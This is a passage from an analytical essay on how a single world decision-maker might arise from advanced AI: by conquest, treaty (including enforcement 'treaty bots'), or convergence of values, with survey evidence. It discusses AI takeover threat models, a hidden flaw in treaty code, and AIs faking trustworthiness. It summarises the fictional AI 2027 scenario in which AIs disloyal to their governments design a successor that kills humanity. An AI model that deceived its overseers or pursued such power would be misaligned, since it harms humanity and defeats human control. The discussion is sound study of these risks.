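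Sceptics can draw the opposite lesson, that the American lead was never decisive, even though the world's richest country had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history. In the discussion below Grace's notes, a reader called Lumifer pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Lumifer argued that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it, even if American bombers could reach them, and might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

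The United States never tried to turn its nuclear monopoly into control of the world, so we can't tell from the record which reading is right. The record is evidence against the idea that a leader will always use its advantage, but much weaker evidence about a lead so large that the leader could win without a war. The monopoly also lasted only four years, and the American government did not know how long it had. In 1949, American intelligence still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953.

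A future leader may be less hesitant if it believes it would otherwise be conquered. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons and warns that authoritarian states could use it for world conquest. A government that accepted this warning would have a reason to stop its rivals from developing the technology, even if it did not want to rule them.

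### How the first AGI project could become a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a group might take over the world without having set out to do so. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it will follow, including in cases that its written rules don't cover. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then quickly led to superintelligence, the board would control systems that might automate almost the entire economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. People appointed to oversee a research project would then be deciding what happened to the world, and it would be up to them whether to give up that power.

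This would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, whether or not anyone accepted its rule as legitimate. How likely it is depends on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how much of it can happen without help from outside the project. According to the note, a private company is the least likely to end up in charge, because its government has far more force and could take it over. A government's project would face other governments, which might threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until they received a copy of the AI.

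An alliance of governments would be the hardest for other states to resist, because it could control the whole supply chain for chips and would have fewer opponents outside it. The note still favours an alliance of democracies if the first project might become a world government, because sharing control among several governments would make a dictatorship less likely.

The note recommends making the arrangement temporary, with a fixed date for renegotiation, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. It also recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the AI, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack the project's facilities. But a promise from a body about to become all-powerful is hard to believe, since nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Forethought describes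 the note as work in progress and its recommendations as weakly held. The note also lists other possible outcomes, including one in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments carry on much as before.

### Rivals that catch up or strike first

Assadi raises the possibility that several countries grow explosively at the same time, or so close together that none gets far ahead. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical analogies that one project could still win if progress were gradual. Kokotajlo presents this as, at best, one argument among many. The six-month example shows how he could be right, but it assumes that progress speeds up near the end. If growth stayed steady and the leader's inventions kept leaking, the same head start would stay small.

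Leaks might become rarer, however. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AIs replace human researchers, no person will know the important secrets, so human spies will have nobody to approach. The leader's AIs would also be better at defending its computers. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, and perhaps of months, if other countries did not attack it or cut off its trade. This answers Davidson's worry about stolen research better than his worry about German factories, because a country that sells robots abroad cannot stop its customers from taking them apart.

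Nuclear deterrence is harder to overcome. Even a poor state may keep its independence if it can destroy a few of the leader's cities, unless the leader can find and disable nearly all of its weapons at once. A superintelligent project might invent a way to do this, but it would have to be very confident in the method, because testing it on a real enemy would start the war. The leader could instead leave the nuclear states alone and wait for its technology to improve. In the meantime it would be a hegemon, but the nuclear states would remain independent.

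A rival state that expected to lose its independence could sabotage the leading AI project by covertly interfering with the training of its models or by attacking its data centres and power supply. If every major power could do this to the others, the threat might deter them all from trying for supremacy. The result would resemble nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because it expects a ruinous response. Even a project not aimed at conquest could provoke an attack, since losing control of a powerful AI would endanger neighbouring states too.

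This kind of deterrence requires rivals to notice in time that a project is close to a decisive lead. They could watch for enormous data centres, but much of the progress might come from better software, which they couldn't see. Bostrom thought governments would probably try to monitor and take over promising projects once experts widely believed that superintelligence was near, but he did not rule out that intelligence agencies would miss the signs completely. Sabotage must also delay the leader more than it delays everyone else, and a leader with better AI might be the more effective saboteur. The threat has to be believable too, and a government might not risk a war over a training run that could turn out to be harmless.

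### What short leads can tell us

AI developers' leads can seem too short to matter. Davidson's example is o1, an OpenAI model that improved its answers by reasoning at length before giving them. He says that the announcement alone, which included a graph of performance against computing power, made similar systems much easier to build. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download.

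But the advantage of a four-month lead depends on how fast the technology is improving. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 26 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 100,000 times as capable. Davidson thinks it plausible that even physical infrastructure could double within weeks near the limits of technology.

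These figures hold only if followers still need four months to catch up when everything else is moving faster. Followers could use their own AIs to help copy the leader, and if copying sped up as much as research did, the four-month lag might shrink to a few days and give the leader no more advantage than before. The advantage depends on how many times the leader's capability doubles before a rival can match it. The race between o1 and R1 is weak evidence about whether AI would speed up research or copying more, because people still did most of both at the time.

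## Union by agreement: bargains, treaties and shared enforcement

A war for control of the world would destroy part of what the winner hoped to gain, so even a power that expected to win might prefer a deal. Rivals that expected to lose would have more reason to want one. But states have often gone to war despite a shared interest in avoiding it, and whatever stopped them from settling could also stop them from uniting.

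### Why both sides should prefer a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treated war as a failure of bargaining. Both sides know in advance that fighting will harm them both, so there should be a settlement that gives each more than it can expect from a war.

Suppose two powers dispute 100 units of territory and wealth. A war would destroy 20 units, and the winner would take the remaining 80. The stronger power has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so by fighting it can expect 60 per cent of 80, or 48 units, and the weaker can expect 32. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger power between 48 and 68 units is better for both than war.

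In general, let $p$ be the stronger power's chance of winning, and let $c_S$ and $c_W$ be the shares of the whole that the stronger and weaker powers expect to lose through the fighting. Both prefer a settlement that gives the stronger power a share $x$ whenever

$$p - c_S < x < p + c_W.$$

Here $c_S$ is 0.12 and $c_W$ is 0.08. As long as war costs both sides something, the range is never empty.

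The argument assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with everything they have. Fearon thinks this is true of nearly all of them, with Hitler as a possible exception. Wealth may make people more cautious still. Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that a rich neighbour is more tempting to rob, but that this matters less than the fact that people who are already rich gain less from each extra dollar. This depends on human psychology, and an AI that valued its billionth unit of wealth as much as its first would not become more cautious as it got richer.

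The argument also assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon points out that states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, and that they can hold a lottery for a prize that only one side can have. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Rival powers could share supremacy by dividing votes on a joint council or taking turns to lead it, even though supremacy seems as indivisible as the Spanish throne did in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War.

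A settlement between two powers becomes a union only if neither can reopen it later. If either can, they are still two powers, even if they have agreed to split the world 60 to 40.

### What blocks the deal

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. The first is private information. Suppose the stronger power has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent, while the weaker power doesn't know about the weapon and still puts its chance at 40 per cent. The stronger power now wants at least 72 units and the weaker at least 32, a total of 104, but there are only 100 to share.

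If the stronger power announces that it has the weapon, the weaker power may not believe it, because a power without the weapon would have a reason to make the same claim. Proving the claim might also give away the advantage. According to Assadi, the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without the proof helping an enemy plan one.

The other reason is the commitment problem, which is that the parties cannot credibly bind themselves to keep an agreement later. Assadi's example is a country that accepts 60 per cent of the disputed resources and then uses them to make new demands. Suppose that the extra resources raise its chance of winning a later war from 60 to 80 per cent. If that war would again destroy 20 units, the weaker power could expect only 16 from fighting, so the stronger power could demand as much as 84. A weaker power that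 foresaw this would do better to fight now, when it can expect 32. Both lose by fighting, because the stronger power can expect only 48 from a war and would have been content with 60, which would have left the weaker power 40.

Fearon explains wars against rising powers in the same way. A rising power would like to dissuade its rivals from attacking by promising to treat them well later, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it was strong. If the rivals could believe the promise, growth in power alone would not cause a war. The problem would be severe for a country about to gain a decisive lead in AI, because its rivals might afterwards have no way to punish it.

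An authority above both powers could enforce the promise. But they would have to create that authority by agreement, and either could back out until it was strong enough to defend itself. A union by treaty is therefore most dangerous while the powers are handing over their weapons.

### Technologies that might make promises believable

Parties sometimes fail to agree because they misjudge their situation. Assadi suggests that German, Russian and Austrian leaders might have held back in 1914 if they had foreseen a total war instead of a limited one, and that AI assistants might help future leaders avoid such mistakes. Other technologies might help parties agree when they already understand their situation.

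Lie detection could reveal how determined a leader is, which no document can prove. But current lie detectors are apparently unreliable, and a leader might one day erase an incriminating memory before the test. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might in principle let a country prove that enough of its missiles would survive an attack without showing where they are. But the proof would depend on accurate data, and someone would still have to check that the missiles existed.

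Assadi describes a possible solution to the commitment problem, which Jon Hovi and collaborators proposed for environmental treaties. Each country would deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if it broke the rules. In the example above, the stronger power could gain up to 24 units by reopening the deal, so a deposit of more than 24 would make this unprofitable. However, whoever held the deposit would have to be able to keep it from a country that had just become much stronger. Cryptographic escrow services, which need no trusted banker, already exist, but for now their main customers are criminals, such as ransomware gangs. A country about to rule the world also might not care about losing its deposit.

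Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement without further orders from either side. A treaty bot could punish a government that broke the treaty, even one that had become too strong for its rivals to confront. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the machine.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest showed how hard that could be. The annual contest invited people to write a program that looked harmless to expert judges but secretly did something malicious. That year, the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, on an imaginary treaty between two nuclear states. Inspectors would measure an object and compare it with a trusted sample, and a computer would show only "yes" or "no", so that they learned nothing else about the warhead's design. Contestants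 had to write code that passed its tests but later accepted fake warheads, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it compared during a real inspection, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead.

The contest shows that experts can miss a trap in a short program, though not that they always will. According to Assadi, Lennart Heim commented that the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does. Even then, the two sides could misunderstand what the proof covered. A treaty bot able to fight a great power would be far more complicated than a warhead detector, and a hidden flaw could give whoever planted it control of the world.

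AIs might be able to make binding agreements by showing each other their code. Each might then verify that the other would keep its word, or both might rewrite themselves so that they had to. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent. If he is right, several superintelligent AIs might form a singleton almost as soon as they met.

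Assadi is not convinced. If future AIs resemble much larger versions of today's machine learning systems, their "code" will mostly consist of learned numbers, and they may be no better at reading or deliberately changing it than people are at reading or rewiring their own brains. He allows that AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read so that others would be more willing to deal with them. But a system that benefits from looking trustworthy also has a reason to fake it, and Assadi thinks it premature to be very confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

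### Bostrom's treaty and a merged AI

In the "Unification by treaty" section of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a world in which several powers have survived the arrival of superintelligence. They could avoid wars, slow dangerous research and settle space at a sensible pace if they agreed on common rules. Those that would be satisfied with a modest share of the universe's resources would also prefer a guaranteed share to a fight that might leave them with nothing.

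Bostrom expects verification to be one obstacle to agreement. Inspectors cost money and may steal secrets, and each side may fear that the other has hidden something from the inspectors. Another obstacle is dividing the gains. If two people could earn a dollar together but each insists on 60 cents, they earn nothing.

The ability to make unbreakable promises would solve the commitment problem, but it could make this second obstacle worse because it would also make threats credible. Suppose a union cannot work without a certain AI, and that AI verifiably binds itself to reject any deal that gives it less than 99 per cent of the gains. The others must then accept at most 1 per cent or get nothing. They could protect themselves by binding themselves first to refuse unfair offers, but if both sides bind themselves to incompatible terms, there will be no deal and there may be a war.

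*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a union between two such machines. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs propose a peace treaty under which they will jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce the peace. The two countries gradually replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that can run only Consensus-1. Both governments believe they have ended the arms race. But neither AI was loyal to its own country, and Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals and later kills humanity.

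The story is fiction written to make a forecast concrete, and is not evidence that such a merger is likely. It does show that the proposal requires the two governments to trust the AIs that designed the machine enforcing the treaty, because only the AIs understand it. The scenario also assumes that the AIs can verify each other well enough to merge, which Assadi doubts.

### Whether danger would force a union

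Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) gives governments a reason to want a union even if they don't expect to fight each other. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom defines devastation as killing at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. The hypothesis is that if invention continues, humanity will eventually draw a black ball, and will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has a limited ability to govern itself, and some people would do almost anything.

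He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Easy destruction.** Small groups or individuals could cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.
- **A safe first strike.** Powerful states could devastate the world and would have a reason to act first, perhaps because whoever struck first would gain an advantage.
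- **Accumulating damage.** Very many people or organisations would each gain from doing slight harm, and the total would be devastating, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- **A hidden hazard.** An invention could cause a disaster that nobody intended. Before the first nuclear test, physicists had to work out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

These dangers call for different remedies. A safe first strike and accumulating damage require governments to restrain one another. Easy destruction mainly requires each state to police its own people very closely. But one careless state would endanger all the others, so the others would also want some control over its police. A hidden hazard requires caution in research more than a world government.

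Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question. Even if it is true, it does not imply that a singleton will form, because a civilisation that fails to govern itself may be devastated. The hypothesis supports the weaker claim that the civilisations that survive tend to be those able to govern globally.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 civilisations establish global governance in time, and that 90 per cent of these survive their black ball, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Then 27 civilisations survive with global governance and 7 without it, so about 79 per cent of survivors have it. But a civilisation at the start has only a 27 per cent chance of both achieving global governance and surviving, compared with 30 per cent if there were no black ball. The danger makes global governance more common among survivors without making any civilisation more likely to achieve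 it.

Danger makes a singleton more likely only if people respond to it by building one. Bostrom cited the League of Nations and the United Nations as signs that they might. The record since then suggests that they respond most easily when they do not have to give up much power. Governments agreed to limit CFCs, and a government that cheated would have gained little more than a useful chemical. Nuclear weapons were a far greater danger, but a state that secretly kept some after its rivals had disarmed could dictate terms to them. When so much is at stake, states most need an enforcer but are also most reluctant to submit to one. Governments set up inspections and signed treaties, but the great powers kept their nuclear weapons.

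Timing is a further problem. *Superintelligence 28*, notes on a later chapter of Bostrom's book for the same online reading group, summarises his argument that collaboration on AI is easier to arrange early, when nobody knows who would win. But few people at that stage think the project important enough to need a treaty, and by the time they do, the leader may have too much to lose by sharing. A disaster could change minds, but only if enough of the world survived to learn from it.

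### States that refuse, and cooperation without a ruler

Even a popular treaty could fail because a few states refused to join. If each of 200 states had an independent 99 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all would join would be only about 13 per cent. A state that knew its signature was essential could also demand large concessions in return.

A union does not need every state to sign, however. If five great powers each had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, all five would agree about 95 per cent of the time, and together they could probably pressure most other states into joining. Assadi thinks a world government is more likely to come about through a mixture of consent and force than through either alone. A nuclear-armed state that refused would be much harder to deal with, and the world would not have a singleton if even one such state remained outside the union's control.

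Another objection is that people don't need a ruler to cooperate. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it unless the state manages it or enforces private ownership. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities, such as the fishers of Alanya, often find other solutions. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have protected common land for centuries without relying on the state, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines have shared scarce water in a similar way. Assadi adds the example of the internet, whose network operators agree on how to route traffic although no central authority can force them to. If states could manage dangerous technology in this way, they could avoid disaster and remain independent.

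These cases refute the claim that cooperation always requires a sovereign, but they may not extend to the dangers that matter most here. A fisher who takes someone else's spot gains only a day's catch, and the neighbours can see this and respond the next morning, but a state might break an agreement on decisive weapons in secret and its rivals might never get a chance to respond. Ostrom's farmers and fishers also lived in countries with police and courts, so they did not have to worry that one of them would seize all the land or fishing grounds by force.

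If states overcame these problems, their cooperation might itself become a singleton. A treaty secured by deposits would not be enough, because a member could forfeit its money and leave. Assadi notes that once global institutions can enforce their decisions directly, they have become a world government. A treaty bot that no state could defeat or switch off would pass the first part of Bostrom's test, the power to prevent any threat to its supremacy. If it only counted warheads, it would presumably fail the second part, control of the major features of its domain. A bot that could also stop states from developing new weapons, seizing territory or settling space without permission would come much closer to passing, even if every government kept its seat at the United Nations.

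### American and Chinese talks at the end of 2026

The United States and China, the two countries with the best chance of building such an enforcer, have so far agreed to exchange information. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article, quotes both governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for it.

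Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement would also be hard to verify, because an outside observer cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

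The two countries kept competing during the talks. In the week of the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's view that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump reportedly said that both leaders wanted regulations, but he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

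An incident channel can reduce the problem of private information by letting each country tell the other about a threat before the other misreads what is happening, but it does not address the commitment problem. The announced agreements include no inspections, deposits or penalties, and no jointly built machine that could punish either country.

Closer cooperation would not necessarily make a singleton more likely. *Superintelligence 28* notes that if a singleton is the default outcome, less collaboration before advanced AI arrives might make one more likely afterwards. If one country would otherwise have won the AI race outright, a treaty that slowed it down might preserve two great powers.

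## Union through convergence of values and culture

Powers that came to want the same thing might unite without a treaty or a war. Bostrom describes one way this could happen as convergent evolution, the biologists' term for unrelated species developing the same trait, as birds and bats both developed wings. Every sufficiently advanced culture would arrive at the same basic values. The other possibility he describes is a self-enforcing moral code, which outsiders join out of self-interest.

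Convergence of values depends on what people would come to care about after enough learning and reflection. Even people who never reflect on morality could adopt a self-enforcing code if following it benefits them.

### How a self-enforcing code could spread

Bostrom says only that the code needs a "sufficient number" of followers and that monitoring must be "sufficiently feasible". A simple model, which is not his, gives a rough idea of how many followers and how much monitoring might be enough.

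Suppose that agents meet at random, and that followers of the code do a favour worth $b$ for anyone they take to be another follower. Following the code costs $k$ per meeting, which covers the favours and anything else the code demands. Let $x$ be the share of agents who follow it. Let $m$ be the quality of monitoring, meaning the chance that followers recognise a genuine follower minus the chance that they mistake an outsider for one. If they never make a mistake, $m$ is 1, and if they are only guessing, it is 0. A follower then receives $xmb$ more in favours per meeting than an outsider does, so joining pays when

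$$x > \frac{k}{mb}.$$

If an agent gains 10 from a favour and loses 2 by following the code, joining is worthwhile once 20 per cent of agents follow it, if monitoring is perfect ($m = 1$). If $m$ is 0.5, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. If $m$ is 0.2 or less, joining isn't worthwhile even when everybody else has joined.

Below the threshold, self-interested followers do better by leaving, and the code dies out. Above it, outsiders start to join, and each new follower makes joining more attractive to the rest, until everyone follows the code. Reaching the threshold is the difficult part. Sincere believers might follow the code against their own interests for long enough to reach it, or the code might start in a place where followers mostly deal with one another. Even if only 1 per cent of humanity follows a code, half the people in one city could follow it.

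A more demanding code is harder to spread. To create a singleton, a code would have to tell its followers what to do about weapons, territory and much else, and they would sometimes lose a lot by obeying it. If the cost in the example rises from 2 to 6, the threshold is 60 per cent with perfect monitoring, and with $m$ at 0.5 the code cannot spread at all. The codes that spread most easily are therefore likely to do the least to coordinate their followers.

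The model also treats everyone alike, but a great power that can make or take whatever it needs gains little from others' favours. It might never join, and a singleton could not form while it stayed outside. Rival codes may also divide the world into two blocs. If each of two codes dominates a continent and favours its own followers, newcomers do best by joining the local one.

People who adopt a rule because it benefits them may later come to believe in it, which would make the code more stable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of polygamy in the Mormon Church. The church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. This shows that outward conformity can turn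 into conviction, but not that a code can spread without a ruler, because the pressure came from a state.

### Why moral views might converge

Assadi distinguishes three arguments that people's unselfish preferences will become more alike. One is that many moral disagreements are really about facts. He imagines a socialist and a conservative who each hand out political literature to benefit the public. They won't work together, although two socialists could save money by sharing the printing. But they may disagree mainly about which policies would solve social and economic problems, in which case better social science might bring them together.

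Another argument assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If careful inquiry can discover those facts, people in the future may agree about ethics for the same reason they will probably agree about physics.

The last argument, which doesn't depend on such facts, is that everyone might end up with nearly the same values after "idealising" them, which means correcting mistakes, removing contradictions and thinking the values through. Assadi thinks convergence is less likely on this view than under realism. There may be several reasonable ways to idealise values, and even the same procedure could give different results for people who started with different values.

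Advanced AI might strengthen all three arguments. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Forethought quotes, compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are barely able to do philosophy at all. A superintelligent adviser might do much better. It could correct its users' factual mistakes and find moral arguments that no human would have thought of.

### Doubts about convergence

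Forethought nevertheless expects people to go on disagreeing. The essay is about whether most people with power would converge on the correct moral view and act on it, which is more than a singleton requires. A singleton could form around a mistaken view if enough people shared it. So the essay's warning that the world may be converging on the wrong values is not an objection to this route, but several of its other objections apply.

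People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought points out that these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everybody has plenty of them. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences can both support a new hospital today. With far more powerful technology, the first might want to create minds that feel undifferentiated bliss and have hardly any preferences, while the second might consider such lives nearly worthless.

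More reflection could also drive people apart. Two people who start in the same place will still be close together after walking ten metres in any direction, but after a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. According to Forethought, humanity has done so little moral reflection that its present agreement is weak evidence of where more reflection would lead. People may also be able to redesign their own minds, or choose advisers that reason in different ways, and both would allow their values to diverge further.

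The comparison is persuasive against anyone who takes present agreement as a sign of later agreement, but less so against a moral realist, who thinks the walkers have a map and a common destination. Forethought accepts that convergence is more likely if realism is true, but argues that the correct view might seem alien to most people. They might then refuse to listen to the arguments for it, or accept them and carry on as before, as many people do when they come to believe they ought to give more to charity.

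If there are no moral facts, small differences may prevent full agreement. Forethought gives the example of two people who have both become classical utilitarians, caring only about the total balance of happiness over suffering. They still have to decide which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently, and their shared theory doesn't force them to give the same answers.

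People may not want an adviser's help with such questions anyway. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Even an adviser with the right arguments might find them hard to get across. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

Values could converge even if nobody were open to argument. Patient people save more than impatient people, so if nothing interrupts the process, they may end up owning most of the world's wealth. Some ideas might also be so catchy that almost anyone who considered them would adopt them and perhaps be unable to give them up. But patient people can have almost any goal, including selfish ones, so they could still be divided. An irresistible idea would lead to uniformity more directly, though Forethought mentions it only as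 a possibility.

These doubts are strong reasons not to expect full convergence, but weaker reasons to expect that the remaining differences would prevent a union. Each of the two utilitarians might lose most of what they value if the other's theory governed the whole universe, but they could agree to use different galaxies. This would be a bargain between people with different values, and it would have the same problems of trust and enforcement as other bargains.

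### A global elite and states that copy each other

A more modest form of convergence may already be under way among governments. In his 2020 blog post *The World Forager Elite*, Hanson asked why competing countries regulate so many things the same way. If one country gives up a useful technology, its rivals should be more eager to try it. But when the United States replaced property rights in radio spectrum with government control, nearly every other country copied it for decades. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it didn't. Early in the covid pandemic, health authorities in many countries planned to treat the virus much as they had treated others, then most changed course at about the same time.

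Hanson attributes this convergence to elites around the world, who talk to each other until they reach a consensus and then press authorities everywhere to follow it. Regulators go along because they would be blamed much more for a failure if they had done something unusual. He compares this to a band of hunter-gatherers, whose members gossip about a problem until they agree on a plan and then follow it, since anyone who refuses loses status. The band has no formal rules or chief, though some members have much more influence than others. In *Abstract Views Are Coming*, he calls this elite culture a "close substitute" for a world government.

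Other explanations fit some of the cases. A commenter on the post suggested that regulators converge because they learn what works, and that new rules usually follow an accident, when grieving families and their lawyers demand that it not happen again. Hanson had already argued against part of this, saying that many of the shared policies are not obviously right and that regulators sometimes all change their minds without strong new evidence. His reply depends on his low opinion of the policies. He also allows that strong countries may have pressured weaker ones over nuclear power because it is so close to nuclear weapons. He credits John Nye with the point that only a few countries can use a new technology at first, so their rules become the standard that cautious latecomers copy.

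*Globalization and the Emergence of a Transnational Oligarchy*, a United Nations University working paper, predicts a similar elite for a different reason. It argues that choosing leaders on merit can produce a class that recruits mostly from itself, and that globalisation will turn this into an international class of technocrats with its own norms and private clubs. Assadi reports Hanson's view that the merging of national elites could eventually produce a kind of world government.

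The sociologists Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) argue in *World Society and the Nation-State* that many features of modern states come from worldwide models of what a state should be, which spread through international associations, scientists and professionals. They imagine a newly discovered island society and predict that it would soon have ministries, a census, modern schools and a seat at the United Nations, whatever its earlier customs.

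Copying of this kind can be superficial. As *The World Polity and Political Culture* explains, a country can adopt an outside model with little difficulty, without reorganising its society or changing its people's personalities. Looking modern may also help it get aid and loans. Meyer and his co-authors call the resulting gap between a state's official commitments and its actions "decoupling".

Governments can adopt the same policy without sharing the same values. One government might ban cloning because its citizens consider it a sin, and another because its officials fear criticism. If the criticism stopped, the second government would lose its reason for the ban, and the agreement could end quickly.

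Another difficulty in using world-society theory to predict a singleton is that sovereignty is one of the things states copy. The newly discovered island would get its own government, recognition from other governments and probably an army. The world would then have one more independent decision-maker, with the same kinds of institutions as the others.

Hanson's elite comes closer to acting as a single decision-maker, because its members discuss what to do and punish those who disobey. But it usually punishes people through blame and loss of status. This works well on a regulator who has little to gain from allowing cloning, but it would work much less well on a ruler who believed that a forbidden weapon would let him dominate the world and who did not care what people in other countries thought of him.

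### What surveys show about values

If growing wealth and contact were making people's values more alike, some sign of it should appear in the World Values Survey, which has questioned national samples since 1981. By 2022, 76 countries had taken part at least twice, and 406,185 of their people had answered. Forty questions about values, on subjects such as religion, obedience and divorce, appeared in all seven rounds. Researchers can calculate each country's average answer to each question and measure how widely those averages are spread.

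The spread grew over time on 27 of the 40 questions, and it grew most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. Between the first and last rounds, it increased by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent on euthanasia and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. At first, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest figures, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did.

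The divergence is modest overall, and most of it came early. Different countries took part in different rounds, which could create a false trend, but the same pattern appears in 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Their values were further apart in the two later decades than in the 1990s, with no clear difference between the later two.

Values can also diverge while every country moves in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020, while Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44. Both societies became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. This helps explain how Forethought can cite the same survey as evidence of a general shift towards secular and self-expressive values as societies industrialise. Hong Kong might be following Canada slowly, in which case the gap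 could eventually close, or it might be moving towards different values.

Some of the evidence favours the second possibility. Income per person roughly doubled in both places over those years, from about $25,000 to $50,000, without bringing their values closer. Rising wealth has generally gone together with more emphasis on personal freedom in Western countries, but much less consistently elsewhere. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike. The statistical link between how close countries are geographically and how similar their values are was about twice as strong in the latest round as in the first. If this continued, it would lead to several regional cultures instead of one.

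These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth pushes everyone towards the same way of life. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson argues that rich people feel safe enough to return to the habits of hunter-gatherers, who were more egalitarian than farmers and settled things by talking. He asked three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of several periods, and to classify each as a move towards foragers' or farmers' ways. Of the changes they could classify, 37 per cent were towards foragers' ways between 1400 and 1726, compared with 89 per cent in the past century. This is weak evidence even for the West, because the same models chose and scored the changes, and it provides no evidence about Asia or Africa.

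Values do not appear to be converging within countries either. The World Values Survey shows no general trend in how much people in the same country disagree with each other. In the United States, election surveys show that groups of voters with different political views moved further apart between 1988 and 2024.

None of this refutes Bostrom, whose prediction has no date and concerns "sufficiently advanced" cultures, which may not exist yet. The survey also covers ordinary people, not the elites in Hanson's theory. But anyone who expects convergence because they think it is already happening has to explain why the clearest trend over these forty years was toward divergence.

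### From shared values to a single decision-maker

Even if values converged completely, rulers would act as one agency only if they wanted the same outcome. Two rulers might both value wealth above everything else and describe their values in exactly the same words, but if each wanted to maximize his own wealth, they would have reason to fight over a gold mine. They would want the same outcome if, for example, both wanted to maximize their combined wealth, whoever owned it.

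So it matters whether people converge on an impartial goal or only on the same kind of selfish one. Two nations that both put themselves first could give identical answers to a survey and still go to war over a border. Forethought gives a more extreme example, in which people want to own more galaxy-scale works of art than their rivals, so at most one of any two rivals can get what they want.

Wealth might make people less selfish. Once they have nearly everything they want for themselves, even a weak wish to help others could determine how they spend the rest. The behaviour of today's billionaires gives this argument little support. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is roughly 6 per cent of the $800 billion their wealth would earn annually at a 5 per cent return.

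Even perfectly impartial agents might work against one another if they disagreed about facts. For example, two governments might both want as few people as possible to die, but one believes that a new AI system will cure most diseases, while the other believes that it will escape control and kill everyone. The second government might try to sabotage the first one's laboratories, and the first might use force to defend them.

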